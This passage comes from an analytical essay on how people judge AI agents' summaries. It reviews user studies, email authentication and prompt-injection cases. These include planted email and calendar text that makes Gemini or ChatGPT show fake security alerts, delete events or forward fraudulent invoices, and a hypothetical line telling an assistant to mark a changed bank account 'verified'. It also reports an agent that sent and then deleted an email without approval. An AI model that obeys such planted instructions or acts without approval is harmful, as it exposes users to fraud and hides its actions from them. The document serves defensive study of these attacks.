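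Some participants knew about the risk but carried on because the agent was so useful, which the researchers call *utility override*. In *algorithmic adherence*, people assume that an agent that performs well must also be secure. In *vigilance degradation*, people become less cautious after good experiences. For example, a teacher who used to think AI needed double or triple checking decided that "this was just fine".

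The sixth pattern, *transparency preference*, is the most awkward for designers because people take a warning as a sign that the system is well run. Participants who missed the attacks often reported a larger rise in trust if they had seen the reminder or the alert. An IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who noticed nothing also rated the experience more pleasant than those who noticed something (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5).

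If this is right, a warning can leave the people it fails to help more exposed than before, but I would want a cleaner comparison before relying on that conclusion.

An alert helps some people notice an attack they would otherwise have missed, so those who still miss it may have been more trusting from the start. Comparing everyone who saw each warning, whether or not they noticed the attack, would avoid this problem.

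The six patterns also come from what people wrote, so they show that these ways of thinking occur, but not how often each one leads someone to miss an attack. The researchers' claim that awareness of risk doesn't lead to safer behaviour also calls for caution. Participants rated the medical attack as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the sample questionnaire told participants about the manipulation before asking how severe it was, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they were thinking while they worked.

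About three-quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems in AI output, but the more confident ones noticed attacks no more often than the rest (8.0% against 8.9%). Of the participants who had the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers therefore recommend training people with simulated attacks, although they did not measure whether participants actually became more cautious.

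### What the numbers can support

The study's methods section gives the three warning groups as 101, 103 and 99 people, while its results tables give 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

The percentages show which set produced the results. No whole number of answers from 103 people comes to 20.0%, and none from 99 people comes to 25.0%, whether each person counts once or once per task. Sixty people doing three tasks each give 180 answers, of which 36 is exactly 20.0% and 45 is exactly 25.0%. Likewise, 8.6% is 47 of the 549 answers from 183 people.

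So the percentages describe tasks, although the study's summary presents the 8.6% as a share of participants. Another table lists 85 people, 28% of the whole sample, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. That is still low, but less startling than 8.6%.

The gap between the notice and the other two warnings is too large to be chance. But random assignment in equal shares would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the warning they saw. The reminder and the alert are only nine answers apart, which could be chance.

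The samples for single tasks are very small. If the 60 people in the alert group were split evenly, about 20 did the email task, so a 15% rate means three people noticed. Two would have noticed at the rate for the one-time notice. With three out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the result can't establish that alerts fail for email.

Findings conflict on whether people who start with less trust in AI are more likely to notice an attack. In one comparison, people who noticed an attack had started with less trust than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), and the researchers conclude that a sceptical mindset protects people. In another, people with low and high initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate (8.21% and 8.33%), and the researchers conclude that initial trust predicts nothing. These two rates are so close to 8.6% that they probably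 cover only the one-time notice. Perhaps sceptics do better only when a warning prompts them, but the researchers didn't test this.

Participants who reported less trust in a particular agent's work were more likely to report noticing something odd. They did so in 23.2% of low-trust answers, compared with 7.0% of high-trust ones. However, they rated their trust after the task, and people who have just spotted a fault will naturally report less trust.

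The researchers also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals do worse than other people. With the one-time notice, 69 professionals noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%), while 114 other participants did so in 33 of 342 (9.6%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

The contrast looks sharper in the two programming tasks, but it depends on only a few people. Professionals scored 0.0% and 9.1%, and the others 8.1% and 13.5%. The others' rates are consistent with three and five people out of 37, and the professionals' 9.1% could be one person in 11 or two in 22. The gap would have closed if one or two more professionals had noticed the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their coding agent, with beginners fixing 16.7% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Those groups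 were also small, at 6, 23 and 7 people, but there is no good reason to think that expertise makes people easier to deceive.

A more basic limitation is that HAT-Lab gave participants no attack-free tasks, so nobody could raise a false alarm. The experiment therefore measures how often people notice attacks, but can't measure calibration. If people who saw the alert would also have flagged 25% of sound work, the alert made them more suspicious without making them better at telling compromised work from sound work.

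With the one-time notice, participants correctly described the attack in 15 of the 47 cases where they noticed something. With the alert, they did so in 31 of 45, a difference that is hard to explain by suspicion alone. But the alert appeared when the output was suspicious, so participants knew where to look. In a real product, an alert would sometimes go off when the work was sound and sometimes miss an attack.

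### Plausible plans

An earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), included sound plans as well as flawed ones. It gave 248 people an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair were flawed, while those for setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan were sound. About half the participants could edit the plans and about half could step in during execution, with one group for each of the four combinations.

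Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted a plan whether it was flawed or sound, which gives a d′ of roughly zero. Across all participants, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.056. The flawed plans were also for riskier tasks, which should have made people look harder.

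Editing the plans didn't improve how well people's trust matched their quality. Of the 121 people who could change the plans, 104 changed at least one, yet in all four groups trust matched quality only about half the time. Their edits raised the success rate for currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it for the alarm plan from about 90% to about 80%. One participant said they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

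Some of these faults were hard to recognise. The currency plan put both transactions into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Although a tutorial had explained the format, most readers would see a plan that covered everything they had asked for. He and colleagues also scored trust against their own rating of the plan instead of the result. They counted the credit card plan as flawed, but the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was sensible. They counted the Japan plan as sound, but without intervention the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time.

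Participants judged the execution correctly 64% of the time, as scored by He and colleagues against actual results. They did better than on the plans but were still far from reliable. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, so its error rate can't be used to estimate that of current agents. The finding about people's judgment probably still applies, because newer models write plans that look at least as tidy.

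### Regret about sound work

People can also be unhappy with an agent whose work they consider good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files and send messages. Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 for the task in which the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. On average, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 objected to it sending the email without asking.

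Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without approval. It resembles the loss of trust that Oh and colleagues found after an agent overreached. High stakes alone didn't produce this regret. Students were much more relaxed when the agent identified which version of an assignment to submit, because they could still check the file before handing it in.

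Students also rated the email the least successful output, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so its quality may explain part of the regret. They all did the tasks in the same order with a single agent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sending from other factors. The agent also hadn't clearly exceeded its instructions, since the task was to draft and send an email. These students wanted a final say even over an action they had requested. One admitted having told the agent to send the message but still expected a chance to review it.

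They could object because they knew the agent had sent the email. In HAT-Lab's email task, the agent also sent a message without approval, and a far worse one, but it then deleted the message, and few participants noticed anything odd. Regret of this kind doesn't protect users from actions they never find out about.

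## Summaries that mix the agent's words with a stranger's

People tend to judge an agent's work as a single piece, as HAT-Lab's participants did, but much of it has mixed authorship, meaning that it combines words or claims from different authors. A morning briefing can contain a promise the user made last week, a request from a stranger and the agent's guess about which is more urgent, all in the same typeface and helpful tone. A reader who can't tell who made each claim may trust a stranger's claim as much as they trust the agent.

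### Quoting, paraphrasing and obeying

Suppose a firm has just repaired Priya's roof, and she gets this email:

> Hi Priya, the repairs came to $2,400. We've changed banks, so please use the account details below. Dan, Marlow Roofing

Suppose the email also contains a line meant for any AI assistant that reads it, asking the assistant to call the new account verified. Priya's agent could handle the email in several ways:

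| What the agent does | What Priya reads |
|---|---|
| Quotes | Dan at Marlow Roofing wrote: "We've changed banks, so please use the account details below." |
| Paraphrases and names the source | Dan says Marlow Roofing has changed banks. He asks for $2,400 to the new account. |
| Paraphrases without the source | Marlow Roofing has changed banks. You owe $2,400, payable to the new account. |
| Obeys | Marlow Roofing has changed banks. You owe $2,400, payable to the new account (verified). |

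If the agent quotes Dan or names him, Priya knows that the change of bank is his claim, and she can ring him about it. If it leaves him out, his claim reads as her own agent's, even though the agent followed no planted instruction and got nothing wrong. If it obeys the extra line, the prompt injection adds only one word, but Priya will naturally assume that her agent did the verifying. The agent might also add "You agreed in May to pay within 14 days", which it found in Priya's sent mail. She will recognise that line as her own, which may make the rest seem more reliable.

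Training an agent never to obey a stranger's text would prevent only the last of these summaries. The agent could still paraphrase a stranger without attribution, which can do much of the same damage. Apple's calm summary of the Australian tax scam was one such paraphrase. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a case in which a forged conversation was enough to mislead a summariser.

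### Alerts that weren't in the original

In most documented cases, the agent follows instructions contained in the text it is summarising. In July 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could put a false security alert into Gemini's summary of an email. In the attack described by Johnivan (2025) in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries*, a user asks Gemini to summarise a harmless-looking message, and the summary includes a warning that urges them to follow a link or call a phone number. The email contains the instruction to write the warning, but a person reading the email can't see it.

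A user who opened the original email would have found no such alert in it, but could still reasonably have thought Google had added the warning itself. The warning's topic was a better clue, because there is no reason for a summary of someone else's email to mention the security of the reader's account.

Google had already introduced or was preparing several defences, including filters for malicious instructions and requests for the user's confirmation. Johnivan noted that some were not yet fully working and that Google promised more in the following months. IT Brew (2025) reported screenshots of the trick still working on 15 July.

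ChatGPT had a similar weakness almost a year later. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, describes tests in which researchers opened a web page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT produced a normal summary, then a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link. The notice and link came from the web page, but nothing on the screen showed this. Permiso had earlier steered Microsoft's Copilot in much the same way with emails.

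On a computer, a user could have spotted the fake by hovering over the link and seeing an address that had nothing to do with OpenAI. Permiso also made a version with a QR code, which the user scans with a phone, so the computer never shows the address.

By Permiso's account, OpenAI's bug-reporting programme first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem. It then classed a fuller report as not applicable, and later as a duplicate, which would mean somebody else had told OpenAI before Permiso did. Permiso's timeline, which ends on 29 May, lists no fix. The fault lay in how ChatGPT displayed other people's text. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) fairly pointed out that nobody had broken into ChatGPT itself.

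A planted instruction can also change a summary in ways that are harder to notice than a stray account alert. The security company Forcepoint ran an email through a summariser with and without such an instruction. With it, the summary had different dates, left out much of the information and gave an invoice amount more than five times the real one. Everything in the summary was on topic, so the reader would have had to open the email to find the changes, which is what people use summaries to avoid. Forcepoint's summariser had no defences, so the test doesn't show how often this would work on a commercial product.

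### When a calendar invitation steers the assistant

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that planted text can do more than introduce false statements into an assistant's answers. They sent calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to their own accounts, then asked Gemini ordinary questions, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini had to read the planted material to answer, and it then followed the instructions in it. They demonstrated 14 attacks on the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions of Gemini.

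Some attacks put spam, phishing or false information in Gemini's reply. Others deleted calendar events, revealed the user's location or opened the windows in a researcher's flat.

The instructions could be as simple as a few words in the subject of an invitation or email, so a user who looked at the original might well have noticed something odd. But the user had asked Gemini about their meetings instead of looking at them. An open window is hard to miss, though few people would connect it with a meeting request. Nassi and colleagues' scale treats a deleted meeting as a minor disruption because the user can easily reschedule it, but with the event gone from the calendar, the user can do that only if they remember it.

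They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They judged likelihood by how easy an attack is to carry out, based on the equipment, expertise, time and prior knowledge an attacker needs and how much the user has to do. An attack can therefore count as "very likely" even if nobody has tried it on a real victim.

Google's response was more substantial here than in the other cases. The researchers reported the attacks in February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. By late June, Google said it had given all users better detection of planted instructions, stricter handling of links and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google's statement also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working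 on Google's products.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In all these cases, researchers attacked their own accounts or test systems. In 2025, Johnivan reported that neither Google nor the researchers knew of a verified victim of the Gemini trick, and two experts told IT Brew they had seen no active attacks of that kind. Sublime Security, an email security company, had described prompt injection against agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proof of concept, and expected to see little of it until such agents became common.

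By October 2026, criminals were at least trying this. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign analysed by Barracuda, another email security company. Each email contained a password-protected attachment to lure the recipient and hidden text aimed at the recipient's assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email written to make a summariser add a false "priority" task of changing a supplier's payment details. This is close to what happened to Priya, except that the agent would invent the request as well as vouch for it.

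Sublime Security then saw an invoice fraud with a similar double design on 22 October, described in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). The emails went mainly to financial controllers, appeared to come from their chief executive or a co-founder, and attached an invoice for around $88,000 with a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also included a made-up earlier conversation. Hidden text contained instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its attachment to what looked like the company's accounts-payable address.

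If an agent obeyed, a colleague could have received the invoice from the controller's account. The controller's familiar name would have made the fraud believable, even though the controller had not read the email.

Sublime Security tested the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and advised reporting it. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, which lists its report of the campaign under 26 October, says that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection completely.

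Attackers do send such emails to real organisations, but how many is unknown, and Barracuda did not say how far the campaign it reported had spread. The accounts of both campaigns describe attempts, and neither mentions anyone losing money. ReversingLabs quoted Steve Wilson of OWASP, a software security non-profit, who had seen signs of experiments and of tools for sale but no evidence of routine, large-scale use. Barracuda and Sublime both sell protection against these emails, so they have a reason to publicise them, but neither claimed more than it had seen.

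The number of known victims would probably be too low. A controller who paid the $88,000 would look like a victim of ordinary invoice fraud, because the visible part of the email was just a fraudulent invoice. To learn whether an agent had contributed, an investigator would have to find the hidden text and then work out what the agent had done with it.

For payments this large, the user doesn't need to know how common the attacks are. Suppose that calling the supplier on a known number takes ten minutes, or $5 at the earlier rate of $30 an hour, and exposes 80% of frauds. For an $88,000 invoice, the call is worthwhile if at least one in 14,000 such invoices is fraudulent.

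### How often emails mislead agents

The best current figures come from *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), which tested persuasion using emails that would be plausible to a human reader, without hidden commands or fake system messages. In one email, the sender posed as a colleague on a software project, mentioned a meeting on Thursday and asked for an access token.

An agent acting as an inbox assistant read each email and chose what to do. Tan and colleagues counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click a link or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply.

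On phishing emails from older public collections, all six agents in the first test had perfect scores. They detected every one and complied with none. Tan and colleagues then used other AI models to write new emails, changing the writing instructions step by step according to how each agent responded. They combined the results into a single susceptibility score:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

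Here D is the detection rate, C is the compliance rate, and F₁ measures how well the agent separates phishing from genuine email. The score combines the three and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on untuned AI-written emails and 0.95 on those tuned against it. A score of 0.95 means the agent detected at most about 10% of the phishing emails and complied with at least 83%. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also missed many of the tuned emails but complied less often, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little.

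In an evaluation of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The agents differ so much that a user could learn very little about their own from an average for "email agents". The perfect scores on the older emails also suggest that an agent's record with familiar scams may not predict how it handles newer ones.

It would be wrong to conclude that these agents mislead their users 45% of the time. The figure is a share of phishing emails and not of all email, and the emails came from a process designed to find each agent's weaknesses. Even for a single attack, it covers only one step:

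chance that the user acts on the attack = chance that it reaches the agent × chance that it misleads the agent × chance that the user acts on the result

If the middle step succeeds 45% of the time, a mail filter stops nine attacks in ten, and the user acts on one misleading result in five, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If the filter stops only one in ten and the user acts on four results in five, it succeeds 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues tested no filters and no users, so we can't tell from their results which figure is closer to the truth. HAT-Lab's participants missed most of the attacks, which suggests that users could often act on misleading results, but the participants had no money of their own at stake.

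The chain also leaves out harm that doesn't involve deceiving the user, such as when an agent sends a stranger an access token. But an agent that misses a phishing email may do no harm if its summary reads "Derek is asking for the access token", because the user can still wonder who Derek is. AgentPhishing scores actions and draft replies but not summaries, so it can't distinguish an agent that passes on a stranger's request from one that endorses it.

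### Google's notices about excluded content

One defence is to keep suspicious material away from the agent. When a user asks Gemini to summarise emails or documents, it first checks them for threats and leaves out any it identifies. According to Google's guidance for administrators, users may then see the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons" if only some of the material is suspicious. If all of it is, or if the conversation itself contains a prompt injection, they may see "A security risk was identified and blocked".

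The second notice is fairly easy to interpret because no summary comes with it, but the first accompanies a summary that looks complete. Suppose a parent asks for a summary of 40 emails from the school and sees a notice that Gemini has left something out. It might have been a scam, or the real message moving sports day to Friday, which a filter had flagged by mistake. The notice doesn't identify the email, the sender or the reason, or even give the number of emails missing. To find out what was missing, the parent would have to compare the summary with all 40 emails.

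Google asks users to send feedback if they think Gemini has made a mistake, but users can't judge that without knowing which email it excluded. There is a case for being vague, since a link to a malicious email might tempt people to open it, and a detailed reason could help attackers get past the filter. Showing the sender's name and the subject line would be less risky.

Users also can't conclude much from the absence of a notice, because the summary would look the same whether every email was harmless or the filter missed an attack. Google's help page advises users to be cautious with shared content from unknown senders and to pay attention to warnings in Gmail. This is sensible advice, but it depends on users looking at the original messages.

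Attackers can also imitate the notices. A user who has learned that Gemini sometimes reports security problems has more reason to believe a false report in a summary, like the one in the July 2025 demonstration. Neither of Google's two notices contains an instruction to follow a link or call a number, which may help users recognize a fake that does.

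## What sender authentication can and cannot tell a reader

The original rules for sending email let anyone put any address in the From line, so impersonation was a problem long before AI agents existed. Mail services have since added sender authentication, a set of technical checks on whether a message comes from the domain it claims (the part of the address after the @).

Sender authentication checks were designed to confirm which company's domain a message came from, and they do that well. A word like "verified" suggests more, but the checks can't confirm that anything in an agent's morning briefing is true.

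### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Suppose Marlow Roofing, the firm that repaired Priya's roof, owns the domain marlowroofing.example. When Dan emails Priya, his message carries two sender addresses, which don't have to match. Mail servers use one, the envelope sender, to handle delivery, and Priya sees the other in the From line.

SPF, or Sender Policy Framework, checks the domain in a message's envelope. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how a domain's owner can list the servers allowed to use it. Marlow publishes its list, and Priya's mail service checks whether the server delivering Dan's message is on it. But a fraudster can publish a list for their own domain, pass SPF with that domain in the envelope, and still write Dan's address in the From line.

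With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), Marlow's server computes a short fingerprint of the message and signs it with a secret key. Priya's mail service fetches the matching public key from the domain named in the signature. If the signature is valid, the signed parts haven't changed since signing, and the named domain has accepted some responsibility for the message. However, the signing domain doesn't have to match any particular address in the message (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*). A fraudster can therefore sign an email with their own domain and put Dan's in the From line.

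DMARC closes this gap by connecting the other two checks to the address Priya sees. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026), the current standard, requires the domain in the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. One match is enough, and by default two subdomains of the same organisation count as a match. Marlow can also publish a request that mail services quarantine or reject messages that fail, but the services don't have to comply.

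Here is how six emails would typically fare if every domain owner involved had set up all three checks:

| What Priya receives | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's email, sent through Marlow's server | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A forgery with Marlow's domain in both sender addresses | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| A forgery with Marlow's domain only in the From line | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Fail |
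| A fraud from marlow-roofing.example, which the fraudster owns | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A fraud from Dan's hijacked account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dan's email, relayed by a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |

DMARC catches both forgeries of Marlow's domain, as it is designed to. It passes the domain with the extra hyphen because the fraudster owns that domain, and Herr and Levine state that DMARC doesn't address lookalike domains. Mail services hesitate to reject every message that fails because some are genuine, as the last row shows.

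### Logos and the blue checkmark

Readers don't normally see the results of these checks. *Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI)* (Blank, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets domain owners have their logos displayed beside properly authenticated messages and gives mail services a way to verify the logos. BIMI was still a draft in its fourteenth version in May 2026, although Gmail already uses it.

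Gmail adds a blue checkmark next to some senders' names. According to Google's *Learn about verified emails*, the checkmark means the sender has verified that they own both the email address and the logo. Gmail relies on DMARC for the address and on a certificate for the logo. An outside certificate authority issues the certificate after checking who owns the logo. The message must also pass Gmail's usual checks for abuse. Readers can point at the checkmark to see information about the sender's domain.

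The checkmark adds some protection beyond DMARC, because a fraudster who registers a domain with an extra hyphen can easily pass DMARC but should have trouble getting a certificate for somebody else's logo. This helps only if readers notice when the checkmark is missing, and they can't treat every missing checkmark as a warning, because an honest roofing firm may never have applied for a certificate. Google's explanation includes no figures on how readers interpret the mark.

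### Identity, honesty and authorship

All of these checks concern who sent a message, and they identify only the domain. DMARC doesn't validate the part of the address before the @, so Priya's mail service has to rely on Marlow to stop an apprentice from sending email as Dan. Large mail providers have to prevent the same kind of impersonation among millions of customers. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which someone with an account at a provider sends a message with another customer's address as the sender. If the provider's server doesn't block the message, it may even add a valid signature.

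Whether a message's content is true, its *honesty*, is a separate matter. Hansen, Siegel and colleagues (2010), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Development, Deployment, and Operations*, warn mail administrators not to confuse honesty with authentication. A valid signature shows that a domain's name is legitimately attached to a message and that the signed content arrived unchanged. It doesn't show that anyone should believe the content, or even that the From line is correct. If Dan sends Priya an inflated bill, DKIM will confirm that the amount wasn't changed on the way, but not that it is what she owes.

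*Authorship* is who composed the words. Crocker and colleagues separated the signer from the supposed author because the signer might be the author's employer or a service that relays mail. Dan could have copied his email from a template or had an AI system write it, and the checks would give the same results. Labels for AI-made content concern authorship, so they don't establish identity or honesty.

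A reader can be wrong about a message's sender, authorship or accuracy without being wrong about the other two. If a forger copies a true invoice word for word, only the sender's identity is false. When an agent writes an accurate reminder and sends it from its usual address, a reader who assumes the user wrote it is wrong only about authorship.

A verified identity can still be useful evidence of honesty over time. Once mail services can identify which messages really come from a domain, they can track how it behaves. Hansen and colleagues suggest that organisations send different kinds of mail, such as receipts and marketing, from different subdomains so that each can build its own reputation. They also advise against dividing mail too finely, because each stream would be too small to show a stable pattern.

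A sender's reputation, like an agent's name and layout, is the same for sound briefings and faulty ones, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. Subdomains wouldn't solve this, because a single briefing can contain both the user's own appointments and strangers' claims, and DKIM signs it without distinguishing between them.

### Forged email and warning cues

Much of what researchers know about how readers respond to failed checks comes from *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018). The study tested how mail services handled forged email, then how people responded when it reached them.

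Few domains were well protected in October 2017, when Hu and Wang scanned the domains of a million popular websites. They found a valid SPF record for 45.0% and a valid DMARC record for 4.6%. Only 0.6% used DMARC to ask mail services to reject messages that failed authentication.

In August of the same year, they had sent forged emails to their own accounts at 35 mail services. Thirty-three of the services, including some that ran all three checks, let at least one into the inbox. The sender's policy made a large difference. Services that checked DMARC stopped nearly every forgery of Facebook's address, because Facebook had asked them to reject emails that failed the check.

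Only nine of the 35 services had any warning cue for forged mail. Gmail's was a red question mark on the sender's icon, and users had to hover over it to learn what it meant. Four of the 28 services with their own mobile app showed a cue in the app.

Reassuring features were far more common. When the forged address belonged to one of the recipient's contacts, 25 services displayed genuine information about that contact beside the forgery. Six showed a photo, 17 a name card and 17 a history of earlier emails, and some showed more than one of these. Hotmail had kept all 12 of the researchers' main test emails out of the inbox, but it delivered a forgery that used an existing contact's address, with a warning. The Czech service Seznam even showed a green tick and the words "trusted address" next to a forged sender.

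These findings matter for agents because an assistant that emails its user every morning soon becomes a familiar contact. They are out of date, though. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests on 30 services about two years later, 23 rejected emails that failed SPF or DMARC and the other seven marked them as spam. Most of the weaknesses Hu and Wang had reported were gone.

### Do the cues change what people do?

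Hu and Wang's experiments on people remain more relevant than their tests of mail services. In the first experiment, 425 people recruited online played an office worker, looked at screenshots of five emails, one of which was phishing, and chose how to respond from a list that included clicking the link. Only some of them saw a written warning on the phishing email that the service couldn't verify the sender.

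Without the warning, between 20% and 44% of participants chose to click, depending on which of four phishing emails they saw. The warning reduced this by 12.3 to 37.9 percentage points. Hu and Wang report the reductions as percentages, but they must mean percentage points, because a relative fall of 12.3% couldn't have been statistically significant in groups of 46 to 65 people.

The warning also reduced clicks when the researchers put it on a genuine email. Participants responded to the warning whether or not it was right, which is reasonable if warnings are usually right. But it means they were relying on the mail service's ability to tell forged messages from genuine ones, and not necessarily getting better at it themselves.

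For the second experiment, Hu and Wang wanted people who weren't expecting a test. They recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users for what they called a survey of email habits, then paid them as though the study had ended. Ten days later, they sent a phishing email that seemed to come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site where they had recruited them. Among those who opened it, 46 of 94 clicked the link when there was no warning (48.9%), and 32 of 86 clicked when there was one (37.2%).

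This is a drop of 11.7 points, with a p-value of 0.13, so it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. A confidence interval is more informative:

standard error = √(0.489 × 0.511 / 94 + 0.372 × 0.628 / 86) ≈ 0.0733

95% interval = 11.7 ± 1.96 × 7.33 ≈ −2.6 to +26.1 points

This range runs from a slight increase in clicking to a drop of more than half. The warning could therefore be useless or very good, and the experiment proves neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size, the researchers would have needed about 275 people in each group to open the email, roughly three times as many as did.

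Hu and Wang conclude that warnings have less effect when people are caught off guard. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the interval overlaps with the range of drops in the role-play. The more reliable finding is that over a third of the people who opened an email with a warning clicked anyway.

Another limitation of the test is that Hu and Wang wrote the warning into the body of the phishing email, because Yahoo Mail had none of its own. They note that most services with warnings displayed them in the same place. That placement matters for interface design because the sender controls the body of an email. A fraudster could use a green banner there to claim that the service had verified the sender, and a reader used to finding official warnings there would have some reason to believe it. The false security alerts in Gemini's and ChatGPT's summaries relied on the same confusion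 about who controls which part of the screen.

### Lessons from web browsers

Web browsers began displaying signs of identity and security well before most mail services did, and experience with them gives little confidence that badges work. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks and removed signs of safety one at a time. Nobody withheld their password when the signs of an encrypted connection disappeared. When the researchers then removed the personal picture that the bank showed customers to prove its site was genuine, 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

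A blue checkmark has the same weakness if readers are supposed to notice when it is missing, because people doing a task tend to look at what is on the page.

Schechter and colleagues also found that people playing a role behaved less securely than people using their own accounts. Hu and Wang worried that role-players would instead concentrate harder on each email than they would in ordinary life. Role-play can apparently distort behaviour in either direction, so no simple correction can turn its results into real-world figures.

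The nearest browser equivalent to Gmail's checkmark was the extended-validation certificate. A company could get one by proving its legal identity to a certificate authority, and browsers then showed its name beside the web address. Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, removed this display for some Chrome users in a very large field experiment and found that most measures of their behaviour didn't change. In follow-up surveys, none of 14 ways of displaying certificates and addresses significantly improved people's understanding of a login page's identity or security.

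Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar in 2019 and replaced the lock icon in 2023. The lock had only meant that the connection was encrypted. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites had encrypted connections, so the lock no longer helped users tell them from honest sites.

Gmail's checkmark may still work despite these results, because it sits next to the sender's name, where people already look, and a familiar logo is easier to recognise than a company's legal name. But a badge can be technically sound without measurably changing what people do, so its designers should have to show that it works.

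### How fraudsters get past the checks

Shen and colleagues identified 14 attacks that defeat authentication itself, many of which exploit differences in how mail systems read the same message. A forwarding service may also add its own valid signature to a forgery. By combining attacks, the researchers sent a Gmail account an email that appeared to come from an administrator at Alibaba's cloud service. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Gmail showed no warning. All 30 services they tested were vulnerable to at least one attack. However, the results are now six years old, and 11 companies responded positively when told of the problems.

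Fraudsters often find it easier to send mail that legitimately passes authentication than to get around the checks. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano et al., 2026) catalogues the current methods and explains how each one works, but doesn't assess how often it succeeds.

The simplest way to mislead readers despite sender authentication is to choose a false name. The sender's name in an email can be any text, and some email programs show only the name unless the reader asks for the address. A fraudster can even enter a trusted email address as the name. Some programs detect this and show the real address, but replacing the @ with a wider character that looks almost the same may fool them. A fraudster can also put a trusted name before the @ of an address at their own domain, hoping that readers won't look any further. In all these cases, authentication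 correctly confirms a domain that the reader may never see.

Fraudsters can also exploit a trustworthy company's own notifications. File-sharing services, for example, often let people add a personal note when they share a document. A fraudster can put a phishing link in the note, and the service will email it to the victim from its own servers. The email has a genuine sender address and should pass every check, even though the fraudster wrote the note.

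### A genuine briefing that repeats a lie

An agent's briefing is structured like one of these notifications, except that anyone who can email the user may be able to supply the text. Suppose a fraudster posing as Dan tells Priya that Marlow Roofing has changed banks, and her agent includes this in its morning email. The claim is false, but the email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it really does come from her agent. It could also qualify for a blue checkmark if the company that runs the agent has one.

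The briefing can also omit evidence that Priya would have had in the original email. If the fraudster forged Dan's exact address, her mail service might have delivered the email with a question mark. If they used the domain with the extra hyphen, no check would have failed, but Priya could have seen the hyphen. A briefing that reads "Marlow Roofing has changed banks" contains neither clue. The briefing's own authentication is correct, but it applies only to the agent's email, not to the one the agent read.

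Priya is right about who sent the briefing, so checking the sender more carefully won't help her. She has to find out where the claim about the bank came from, and authentication can't show that.

### A forged briefing

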